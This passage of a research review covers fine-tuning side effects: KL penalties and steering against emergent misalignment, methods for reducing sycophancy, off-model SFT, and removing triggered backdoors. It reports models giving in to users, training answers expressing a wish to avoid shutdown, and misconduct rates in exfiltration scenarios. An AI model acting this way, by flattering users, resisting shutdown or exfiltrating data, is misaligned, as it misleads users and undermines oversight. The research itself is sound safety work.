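Adding one word from another category to the new training data repaired that word but few others. With five words, the benefit began to spread. Random strings recovered first and negative emotions last. Kaplan and colleagues' account of overlap would predict this order, since negative emotions are closest to the words whose rule had changed. But the random strings followed a different colour rule from the start, which could also have made them easier to recover.

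A protected set therefore has to resemble the behaviour it is meant to protect. In the sycophancy experiment, only corrections of wrong divisors prevented the model from confirming wrong divisors, while corrections about capital cities did not.

Mixing can work with better examples. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,400 examples of bad medical advice and added about 270 ordinary instructions with good answers. The share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 4.4%. It fell to 1.5% when they excluded refusals and picked examples that were much harder to predict for deliberately misaligned models than for the original model. The model still learned the narrow task, giving as much bad medical advice as it did without the added instructions. Since this set was about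 as large as the one that failed for Azarbal and colleagues, the kind of example probably matters more than the number.

These low rates may be too optimistic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and good answers, and misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions but returned when the prompt resembled the coding data. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers to such prompts were misaligned. In a related experiment with a different dataset, a model with the same kind of hidden misalignment scored as well on TruthfulQA as the original model, so a test of factual accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

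### When a KL penalty blocks the intended change

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the new training examples themselves, not to a separate protected set. They varied its strength λ, and the strength α of preventative steering. After training on bad medical advice, the shares of misaligned answers were:

| Protection | General questions (%) | Medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 |
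| KL, λ = 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Steering, α = 1 | 2.5 | 52.6 |
| Steering, α = 3 | 0.5 | 41.9 |
| Steering, α = 5 | 0.2 | 29.7 |

The last column measures how well the model learned the narrow task. Weak steering removed most of the general misalignment without reducing narrow learning, while the KL penalty had to be strong enough to interfere with narrow learning to do the same. Steering was less selective with bad legal advice. At α = 1, general misalignment fell from 25.3% to 9.5%, but narrow learning also fell, from 22.7% to 13.7%.

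A fifth method, which penalizes changes in activations, barely changed either measure at any of five strengths between 0.01 and 1. This suggests that even the largest strength was too weak to test the method properly.

The KL penalty did more harm on a harmless task that contradicts what the model has learned. Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. If + and × swap roles, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. They also trained the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese. The scores are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

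| Task | Original model | No protection | KL, λ = 0.1 | Steering, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 | 36.8 |
| + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| All four operators changed | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new operators. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents a model from learning tasks that need very different behaviour. That explains the arithmetic result but not the Faroese one, since the original model also scored zero on Faroese. The difference may be that the Faroese answers appear in the text given to the model, so it only has to learn to find and copy them, without overriding anything it learned earlier.

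The failure is still surprising because Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation used λ = 1 and hardly reduced the learning of new facts. If both penalties had the same form, λ = 0.1 should leave at least 91% of the probability for the new answer. The studies may scale the penalty differently, for instance by summing it over an answer's tokens instead of averaging it. Kaplan and colleagues also used a different teacher, a copy that had already learned the question format. Kaczér and colleagues trained for only one pass, and Azarbal and colleagues found that longer training with a KL penalty eased the trade-off. A developer therefore can't copy a value of λ from one study to another, and has to check separately that the model has learned the task.

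Steering failed when the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on GSM8K, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector present during training, accuracy was 66.0% at α = 1 and 38.3% at α = 5. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answers, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce good answers itself before it can be rewarded for them, and the vector may have made such answers too rare. A KL penalty did less damage at low strength, with accuracy reaching 87.7% at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1 accuracy was 61.3%, below the original 66.3%.

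The choice of task can also make a KL penalty look better than it is. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that in the bad medical advice task, the intended change is narrow and the side effect is broad, so any method that limits generalization will score well. Developers usually want the intended change to generalize too, so the researchers built nine set-ups in which both the wanted and the unwanted trait could spread. In one, the model was supposed to learn to answer in French from a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports.

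The KL penalty had the worst average result across the nine set-ups among the four existing methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three strengths for each. Preventative steering was among the better ones. Their own method, which uses a removable LoRA addition instead of a vector to supply the unwanted trait during training, did better still, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly tended to retain less of the wanted one.

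## Reducing sycophancy: when lost knowledge weakens the intended change

A model can usually lose old facts and still show the intended change in full. Reducing sycophancy is an exception, because a model can only keep a correct answer under pushback if it can still produce that answer in the first place. Training that makes a model less likely to give in but damages its factual knowledge may hardly improve its accuracy when users disagree with it, which is what matters to them.

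### Knowing the answer and holding to it

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of questions and keeps 60% of those answers when a user objects. It is then right under pressure on 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the questions. Fine-tuning raises the share it keeps to 85% but cuts the share it knows to 60%. Its accuracy under pressure is now 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%, a gain of only 3 points. If it still knew 80% of the answers, its accuracy under pressure would be 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%.

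This leaves out the questions that the model gets wrong at first. A user who objects to a wrong answer is right, and the objection may lead the model to correct itself. The full formula is

accuracy under pressure = K × H + (1 − K) × R

where K is the share of first answers that are right, H is the share of right answers the model keeps, and R is the share of wrong answers it corrects. Training that simply makes a model stubborn raises H and lowers R.

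Knowledge can also weaken without disappearing. In the opening example, fine-tuning reduced the margin of a right answer from 2.2 to 0.4. If a user's claim shifts the margin by 1 towards the wrong answer, the original model keeps its answer and the fine-tuned model switches to the wrong one, although both answer correctly when nobody objects. Damage that a closed-book test misses could therefore lower H.

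How much the margin matters seems to depend on the kind of pressure. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured separately how firmly a model held an answer and how far a user's claim moved it. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. When an objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Under that kind of pressure, lost knowledge would cause harm mainly through K.

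Few studies of sycophancy training report K and H separately. Most report how often the model sides with the user, which can fall while accuracy under pressure stays the same. Azarbal and colleagues isolated H by leaving out questions the model couldn't answer, but this method can't show how a change in K affects accuracy under pressure.

### Training only on claims the model can judge

An early remedy for sycophancy depended on the model's existing knowledge. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that both scaling up and instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models agree more with users' opinions. The models also agreed with false sums when the user did, even though they could otherwise identify the sums as wrong. To counter this, they generated training examples from public language tasks, in which a user states an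 opinion about a claim whose truth does not depend on that opinion.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) leaves out claims whose truth the model can't already judge and mixes the new examples with existing instruction data. The filter makes sense because, when the model knows the answer, an example can teach it to rely on that knowledge and ignore the user. Otherwise, the example can only teach it a new fact or reward a guess. The added instruction data works as replay.

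O'Brien and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and tested it on survey questions in which the user first gives an opinion. On questions about language-processing research, the share of answers that matched the user's view fell from 91.3% to 49.3%. It fell less on philosophy questions, from 90.4% to 79.7%, and stayed near 50% on politics questions.

These questions have no agreed right answer, so they measure the user's influence rather than accuracy under pressure. A score near 50% is also ambiguous. A model that ignored the user would score about 50%, but so would one that always picked the first option, if the answers that match the user's view are split evenly between the two positions.

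### When the first answers get worse

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models questions from five datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and asked for a final answer. Llama 2 13B abandoned 1,941 of its 2,393 correct answers.

The researchers trained the model to be less sycophantic in two ways. Ordinary SFT used conversations in which the assistant defends a right answer or apologises for a wrong one. Pinpoint tuning used the same data but changed only a few attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer. To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a prompt in which the user challenges its answer, then replaced one head's output with its output for a prompt in which the user agrees. They counted the head as important if this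 made an apology much less likely. They trained the 64 most important heads in Llama 2 13B, about 4% of the total, and froze everything else.

The table breaks down the results using the formula above. The third and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the other three, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and training | First answer right (K) | Right answers kept (H) | Right both times | Wrong, then right | Right after the challenge |
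|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, original | 49.0 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 21.1 | 30.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, SFT | 34.3 | 84.1 | 28.8 | 3.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, pinpoint tuning | 47.0 | 86.7 | 40.7 | 6.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 56.7 | 43.4 | 24.6 | 13.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 14B, SFT | 57.3 | 81.3 | 46.6 | 5.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 14B, pinpoint tuning | 57.4 | 86.5 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 55.2 |

SFT added 65 points to the share of right answers that Llama kept when challenged, but less than 2 points to its accuracy after the challenge. The fall in first-answer accuracy (K) explains much of this gap. If K had stayed at 49.0% and the other two factors had changed as they did, Llama would have been right 43.7% of the time after the challenge, a gain of about 13 points.

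But the model may not have lost facts. Its MMLU score was 52.4% both before and after SFT, while its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 33.9% to 25.3%. Two of the five datasets in the challenge test are mathematical, so weaker mathematics could explain part of the fall in K, and a change in how the model writes its answers could explain more of it.

Another possible explanation is the training data. In the conversations that end with an apology, the assistant's first answer is deliberately wrong. If training covered that turn as well as the apology, it directly taught the model to give wrong answers. Pinpoint tuning used the same conversations with little loss of knowledge, but it froze most of the weights that could have learned those answers.

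In Qwen 14B, SFT did not reduce first-answer accuracy, and accuracy after the challenge rose by 14.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. A simpler explanation is that they fine-tuned Qwen with a learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate they used for Llama. Fine-tuning changed Qwen's outputs much less, with a KL divergence from the original model on ordinary web text of 0.0011, compared with 0.0476 for Llama. Llama might also have kept its first-answer accuracy at Qwen's learning rate.

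### The number of heads as a protection strength

In pinpoint tuning, everything outside the chosen heads is protected, so training fewer heads means stronger protection. Chen and colleagues varied the number in Llama 2 13B, with these results in percent:

| Parts trained | First answer right | Right answers kept | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 48.5 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| 16 heads | 48.8 | 69.0 | 44.4 |
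| 32 heads | 48.2 | 76.8 | 45.4 |
| 64 heads | 47.0 | 86.7 | 47.6 |
| 64 random heads | 49.5 | 74.1 | 45.9 |
| 64 heads and one MLP layer | 43.6 | 84.8 | 43.9 |

Protecting all but eight heads preserved the model's first answers but blocked most of the intended reduction in sycophancy. Within the range of 8 to 64 unprotected heads, weaker protection was clearly better, because leaving 64 heads unprotected instead of 8 lowered first-answer accuracy by 1.5 points but raised accuracy after the challenge by 11 points.

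Training a single MLP layer as well lowered first-answer accuracy by another 3.4 points, more than training all 64 heads had. Accuracy after the challenge fell by 3.7 points, although the model kept nearly as many of its right answers when challenged. Here the loss of knowledge, or at least of correct first answers, did weaken the result. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that training attention alone left most old facts intact, while training MLP layers did not.

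Randomly chosen heads did almost as well after the challenge as the heads selected for their importance, though the results varied more from one random choice to another. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training only a small number of attention heads, whichever they are. LoRA applied to the whole network also preserved general ability, with 37.9% on GSM8K, and the model kept 79.7% of its right answers.

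Deleting weight changes after SFT was less successful. The researchers removed a random 98.7% of the changes and enlarged the rest to compensate, but the GSM8K score stayed at 26.9%. Ye and colleagues had better results when they undid the largest relative changes and did not enlarge the others.

SFT caused wider losses in the other Llama 2 models and in Mistral 7B, but some of the scores probably reflect changes in the form of the answers. Mistral fell from 65.8% to 8.2% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must often have given no answer that the test could count. Llama 2 70B fell from 37.8% to 8.9% on HumanEval, the programming test. With pinpoint tuning, Mistral scored 66.7% on StrategyQA and Llama 2 70B scored 36.6% on HumanEval.

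### General damage with knowledge intact

A model can lose considerable general ability and still keep the knowledge it needs to resist user pressure. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answer whether or not the user suggests one. Each training pair contained an MMLU question and the same question with a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think it's B".

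In the SFT version, the original model answers the plain question, and training teaches the new model to reproduce that response when it sees the hint. In the on-policy version, the model being trained writes its own response to the question with the hint. A frozen copy of the original then scores each token of this response as if it had seen only the plain question. Training reduces

log (probability under the current model, with the hint) − log (probability under the frozen copy, without the hint)

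averaged over the current model's own responses. This average is a KL divergence, so the penalty that elsewhere protects old behaviour is here the means of making the intended change. The frozen copy supplies the model's own earlier knowledge as the standard, whether that knowledge is right or wrong.

Han and colleagues report how often each model chose the suggested wrong option, and how much of that was due to the hint. Subtracting one from the other gives the share who would be wrong anyway, that is, how often the model chose the same wrong option without a hint:

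| Model | Training | Wrong option chosen with hint (%) | Same option chosen without hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 16.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | On-policy | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron 30B | None | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| Nemotron 30B | SFT | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| Nemotron 30B | On-policy | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | SFT | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 6.7 | 5.5 |

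The last column hardly changes. The test set pairs each four-option question with each of its three wrong options, so the total error rate without a hint is three times this figure. Accuracy without a hint was therefore about 81% to 84% in every row. Neither method measurably reduced the models' knowledge of these subjects, and the on-policy version was better because the models kept their answers more often.

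This is most striking for gpt-oss-20b. SFT lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points on three other tests, covering graduate-level science, instruction-following and competition mathematics, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of the original. Yet when there was no hint, the SFT model chose the option the hint would have suggested almost exactly as often as before. The general damage therefore doesn't explain why SFT reduced sycophancy less. However, the percentages leave out responses from which the researchers could extract no answer, so they could miss damage that led to such responses.

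Individual responses also suggest a failure to stick to the correct answer. One question asked which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, with a hint that "a leading expert" favoured saturated fat. The SFT version of Qwen3 8B recalled the relevant trial and identified the right answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then chose saturated fat because the prompt attributed that answer to an expert. The on-policy version recalled the same trial and gave the right answer.

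It is less certain that on-policy training itself prevents general damage. The study gives two conflicting learning rates for the on-policy sycophancy runs, half the SFT rate and five times the SFT rate. If the lower rate is correct, smaller steps may have contributed to the advantage of on-policy training.

Together, these two studies report first-answer accuracy before and after training for five models. Accuracy fell substantially only in Llama 2 13B, and that model's stable MMLU score makes a broad loss of facts unlikely. As the arithmetic shows, lost knowledge can cancel much of a gain in steadiness, but there is little direct evidence that this has happened, and general degradation is better documented.

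### Changing a few neurons or one matrix

If sycophancy depends on a small part of the network, a developer can protect the rest by not training it. O'Brien and colleagues looked for that part among the MLP neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Next, they trained a simple classifier on these features to distinguish sycophantic responses from others, and traced its largest weights back to individual neurons. They then trained about 3% of the MLP neurons with a KL penalty and froze the rest.

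In Gemma 2 2B, the share of answers that matched the user's view fell from about 91% to 50% on language-processing research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy. On politics it rose from 50% to 80%. Training that reduces one form of sycophancy can evidently increase another, even when 97% of the neurons stay fixed. Some of these changes could also occur if the model had just started choosing one answer position more often. The benchmarks measure sycophancy, so they don't show whether the model kept its factual knowledge.

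In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël makes a stronger claim about where sycophancy is located in a model. Noël studied eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on the strongest input and output directions of a single MLP weight matrix. Reducing the gain along those directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points without any training. Increasing the gain raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs, which is good evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour.

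Unlike the compression in Sanchez's toolkit, this changes the directions with the largest gains, the ones that *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* protects, so it is a risky place to intervene. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, accordingly sets a limit on the strength of the change:

|α| much smaller than 1 / SNR

Here α is the dose and SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio that Noël calculates from the layer's weights. If the ratio is 5, for example, the dose should stay well below 0.2. Strong compression causes capability losses that are not proportional to the dose. Noël reports that, within the safe range, Gemma-4-E2B became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

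The exception was Mistral 7B v0.3, in which the behaviour is spread across many directions and changing one matrix doesn't work. Noël predicted this from the weights before testing the model's behaviour. A developer could therefore tell in advance whether such a small change might work.

A matrix that controls a forced choice between two answers may not control every kind of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. The responses were so similar that a classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time. From layer 14 onwards, however, a linear classifier could separate the internal activations perfectly, and the three kinds also used different attention circuits. They could still all pass through a single matrix, but these differences make a test on one kind a poor guide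 to the others.

After Chen and colleagues used pinpoint tuning on Llama 2 13B, the model kept most of its right answers when challenged, but the share of its survey answers that matched the user's opinion fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Ordinary SFT reduced that share to 80.7%. When O'Brien and colleagues used pinpoint tuning on Gemma 2 2B, it made almost no difference on the same kinds of survey question.

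### How changing one behaviour moves others

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured such side effects directly in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026). They divided sycophancy into agreement about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. For each subject, they compared the model's activations on matched pairs of prompts, one encouraging agreement and the other discouraging it, and took the two directions along which the differences varied most. They then removed those directions from the activations at one layer while the model ran.

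The outcome is the change in a decision margin, the log-probability of the agreeing response minus that of the alternative. A change of −3 divides the odds of agreement by about 20. Each range in the table covers the effects on all five subjects:

| Directions removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | +1.0 to +2.3 | −2.4 to −4.4 | −3.1 to −7.0 |
| History | −1.7 to −3.1 | −2.7 to −4.7 | −1.6 to −3.0 |
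| Mathematics | −2.3 to −3.8 | −5.7 to −7.3 | −5.5 to −9.7 |
| Science | −0.2 to +1.7 | −5.3 to −6.8 | −4.0 to −7.1 |
| Opinion | −7.1 to −8.3 | −1.1 to −1.9 | −6.5 to −9.8 |

Removing the directions for one subject nearly always changed agreement about all the others by a similar amount. In Llama, removing the opinion directions changed agreement about opinions less (−1.1) than removing the mathematics directions did (−5.7). In Gemma, removing the geography directions made the model more likely to agree on every subject, including geography. A developer trying to reduce agreement on one subject could therefore increase it on all of them.

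Noël's exception also needs qualifying. No single matrix controls sycophancy in Mistral, but removing two directions from the model's activations changed its sycophancy a great deal. Activations at a late layer combine the outputs of many earlier matrices, so a behaviour can be spread across the weights and still be concentrated in the activations.

Sharma and colleagues tried to explain the side effects with two measurements. One is the overlap between two subjects' directions, after removing what they share with the decision itself. The other is the angle between a subject's directions and those most closely tied to the decision. Overlap alone predicted the side effects poorly. In Gemma, the history and science directions overlapped by 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, but removing the history directions reduced agreement, while removing the science directions mostly increased it slightly.

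The angle helps predict effects in Llama, where the opinion directions were furthest from the decision and had the smallest effects. It doesn't for Gemma's geography and opinion directions, whose closest angles to the decision were similar (47° and 44°) but whose effects were opposite. The two measurements may help identify where side effects are likely, but a developer still has to test which way the behaviour will move.

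Reducing the intervention's strength shrank both the damage and the intended change, as with a single MEMIT edit, and did not make the intervention more selective. Experiments on refusal removed directions for one category of harmful request and measured the effect on others. In Gemma, the effect on the target category was 3.26 at full strength, 0.76 at half strength and 0.09 at a tenth, while the largest side effect was 3.33, 1.08 and 0.20, respectively. Removing three directions per category instead of two increased the average side effect in Gemma from 3.8 to 5.1 without increasing the effect on the target.

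All these effects occur between categories of refusal or between subjects of sycophancy, not between refusal and sycophancy. Sanchez's steering experiments, in which less sycophancy came with worse bias detection, come closer to testing whether changing one behaviour affects another. Neither project shows that the model lost facts, because a decision margin can change while the knowledge behind it stays the same.

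### Disagreeing with users who are right

In the training pairs of Han and colleagues, the hint was always wrong, so the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggests instead of ignoring the suggestion. A model that did either could have scored well on the test, because its hints were always wrong too.

The figures from Chen and colleagues include cases where the user is right, because their simulated user objected to every answer, including wrong ones. When the first answer was wrong, the original Llama 2 13B corrected itself in about 41% of cases, compared with 5% after SFT and 13% after pinpoint tuning. In Qwen 14B, the rate fell from 31% to 14% after SFT and 13% after pinpoint tuning. These rates follow from the first table, where they are R in the formula.

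Some of the lost corrections had probably been luck. A model that switches its answer whenever someone objects will sometimes land on the right option, and the original Llama switched very often. But the training conversations explicitly taught the models to admit mistakes, and they still became much less likely to correct them. For Llama, the contribution from answers that went from wrong to right fell by 17.8 points after SFT, which almost cancelled the 19.6 points gained from right answers that stayed right. Lower first-answer accuracy and fewer corrections both kept the net gain small.

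Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, checked whether steering makes a model contradict true statements. They added vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate to the activations at one layer. Other researchers had extracted these vectors without data about sycophancy. On philosophical survey questions, the three roles reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen3 32B. Part of the effect in Qwen may not depend on the role, because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average.

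They then tested the steered Qwen model on eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With Devil's Advocate, three cases remained unresolved. An AI reviewer graded each response by whether it included the correct fact, so a response that objected to a true claim and then stated the fact correctly could still pass.

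Sixteen claims are also too few to rule out a serious problem. Only the eight true claims test whether the model wrongly contradicts a user, and a model that failed on 31% of true claims would still pass all eight about one time in twenty. A better test would use many true and false claims and check, before and after the intervention, whether the model knows the answer to each.

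## Training on another model's answers, and how lost performance was recovered

A model that gets a question wrong after training may have lost the answer, or it may still store it but no longer produce it. A test score alone can't distinguish the two. For example, Llama 2 13B gave worse first answers after training against sycophancy, but its MMLU score stayed the same. Whether the knowledge is lost matters to developers because a little further training may restore an ability the model has only stopped using, whereas they would have to teach it lost facts again.

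Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. Typically the model learned a small addition on top of them, a "wrapper", that made the abilities seem to have changed. After fine-tuning on another task that needed a hidden ability, the model began to use that ability again within a few gradient steps. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model for an unrelated purpose can therefore accidentally remove the wrapper that made it safe.

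### Answers in another model's style

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. This is called off-model SFT, and it can lower the student's scores even when the teacher is the stronger model. To isolate this effect, de la Fuente and Conmy varied which model wrote the training text while keeping the content much the same (*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, 2026). They started with GPT-4.1 answers that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. They then had different models rewrite these answers to make the reasons more explicit, and trained a small student, Qwen3.5 4B, on the results.

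The original student scored about 73% to 74% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% to 69%. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5, it scored 57% to 60%. Rewrites by Qwen3.6 27B, a larger model from the student's family, did no more damage than the student's own.

De la Fuente and Conmy, following earlier research, suggest that off-model training pushes the student into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. The damage was indeed greater when the student assigned the rewrites a lower probability, but the teachers differed in other ways too, so this correlation doesn't show that unfamiliarity was the cause. In the animal-welfare experiment, however, MMLU scores showed no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell about equally with both.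 If an unfamiliar style were the whole explanation, MATH scores should have fallen more with the off-model rewrites, because MATH problems also take many steps.

Training on the student's own rewrites had a cost, since the student learned both traits less strongly than from GPT-4.1's.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

The losses were larger in a more realistic case. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3 32B on about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence meant to make Qwen less self-interested. Qwen's GPQA score fell from 70% to 48%.

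Much of this fall came from questions the model never finished answering. In a version of the experiment that trained all the weights, the model scored 50.5% and gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. Dividing each model's score by its share of finished answers gives an accuracy on finished answers of about 71% for both, which might suggest that the trained model knew as much as before.

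That comparison is misleading because the trained model mostly failed to finish hard questions, so the questions it did finish were easier. The original model was more accurate on those same questions, so part of the loss was a real loss of accuracy. A longer response limit would not have helped much, since the trained models usually answered well within the limit if they answered at all.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) likewise reports separately how often a model produces valid reasoning and how accurate its answers are when it does. In these experiments, fine-tuning could improve chemistry results while suppressing valid reasoning. Methods designed to preserve the reasoning, such as leaving it out of the training loss, kept valid reasoning common and still improved chemistry results. The accuracy of answers with valid reasoning should be interpreted as cautiously as the GPQA comparison,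 because a model may produce valid reasoning only on the easier questions.

### Did the old behaviour return too?

If off-model training only changes how a model reasons, a little training on its own earlier answers should restore its performance. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with answers that the original Qwen3 32B had written to general instructions. They also measured misconduct, the average rate of harmful choices in test scenarios about murder and about exfiltration (smuggling data out). The philosophy was meant to lower this rate. The results in percent were:

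| Training | GPQA | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 40–46 |
| Opus's answers | 48.0 | 1.8–2.7 |
| Opus's answers, then Qwen's own general answers | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Opus's answers and Qwen's own, mixed from the start | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Opus's answers without the 5% most surprising tokens | 63.3 | 4.3 |
| Answers about the philosophy written by Qwen | 60.6 | 12.1 |

Training on general instructions afterwards fully restored the GPQA score but also undid the intended change in conduct. These examples had nothing to do with graduate-level science, so they are unlikely to have taught the answers. Mixing the same kind of examples in from the start, as about 23% of the data, preserved most of the ability and nearly all of the improvement in conduct. The result for training afterwards comes from a separate, earlier run, so the size of the difference between the two approaches is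 uncertain.

In the last row, Qwen lost over nine points even when trained on philosophical answers it had written itself, so training on another model's text can't be the only cause of damage.

The result depended on the source of the protected examples, as in the replay experiments by Marek and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues. Mixing in Sonnet's answers to the same general instructions left GPQA at 38.9%, and the model finished only 52.5% of the questions. With Qwen's own answers, GPQA was 71.7% in this comparison, and the model finished 99.0% of the questions. Each version had only one training run.

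*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* (2026) reports a better outcome from training a model on its own answers afterwards. The researchers started with fifteen versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Fine-tuning these models on answers from Llama 3.1 8B (off-model SFT) was meant to remove the backdoors, but it also made the models worse at mathematics. A few more training steps on answers the models had produced before the off-model SFT often restored the MATH-500 score, with little increase in the backdoor behaviour.

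In the runs examined step by step, the balance between mathematics performance and behaviour was best after only ten steps, or 320 examples. Another method, which trained the model on its own answers only when the prompt carried a special tag, did worse than off-model SFT alone.

The amount of recovery training may explain why the old behaviour returned in one study but mostly did not in the other, since de la Fuente and Conmy had nearly 3,000 recovery examples. The type of behaviour may also matter, because a backdoor needs its trigger, which the recovery examples did not include, whereas the misconduct in the other study had no trigger. Nobody has tested either explanation. The backdoor results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the best points of each run using the measured rate of the backdoor behaviour, which a developer can't measure without knowing the trigger.

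### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

*RL's Razor* offers a more general reason to train on a model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and scores on older benchmarks that SFT and reinforcement learning could reach over dozens of training settings. Older scores hardly changed as the model improved through reinforcement learning, but they fell sharply with even small gains from SFT on mathematics. The contrast may be smaller with a well-chosen learning rate, which Lin and colleagues found can prevent much of the damage from SFT.

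In reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, the model trains on answers it has just written, and it usually learns from its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two features on science questions. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved more old ability and changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. One of them trained only on the model's correct answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

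An example shows why this moves the model less. Suppose a task accepts any even digit as correct, and the original model gives 50% to the digit 4, 20% to 0 and 30% to odd digits. Keeping only its correct answers raises 4 to about 71% and 0 to about 29%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. An SFT dataset in which every label is 0 is just as correct, but for a model that learns it, the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the fully correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

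In their toy experiment, which had a similar task, a small network first learned to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. The researchers calculated which fully correct labelling was closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. In this setting, the outputs the network learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

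In the toy experiment, KL divergence predicted forgetting better than the other measures tested. Three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and two measures of change in activations accounted for 52% and 55%. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty on outputs can protect old facts better than a penalty on weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also traced the sparse weight changes seen in reinforcement learning to rounding. With more precise numbers, the changes were no longer sparse and performance was the same, which is evidence against the theory that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights.

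The theory and the measurements differ slightly. The proof concerns the divergence of the new model from the old one, while the best predictor was the divergence of the old model from the new one. In the toy experiment the two predicted almost equally well, at 93% and 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues also can't explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. They measured performance straight after training, so they can't tell whether the model could have recovered.

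### Filtering the weight change

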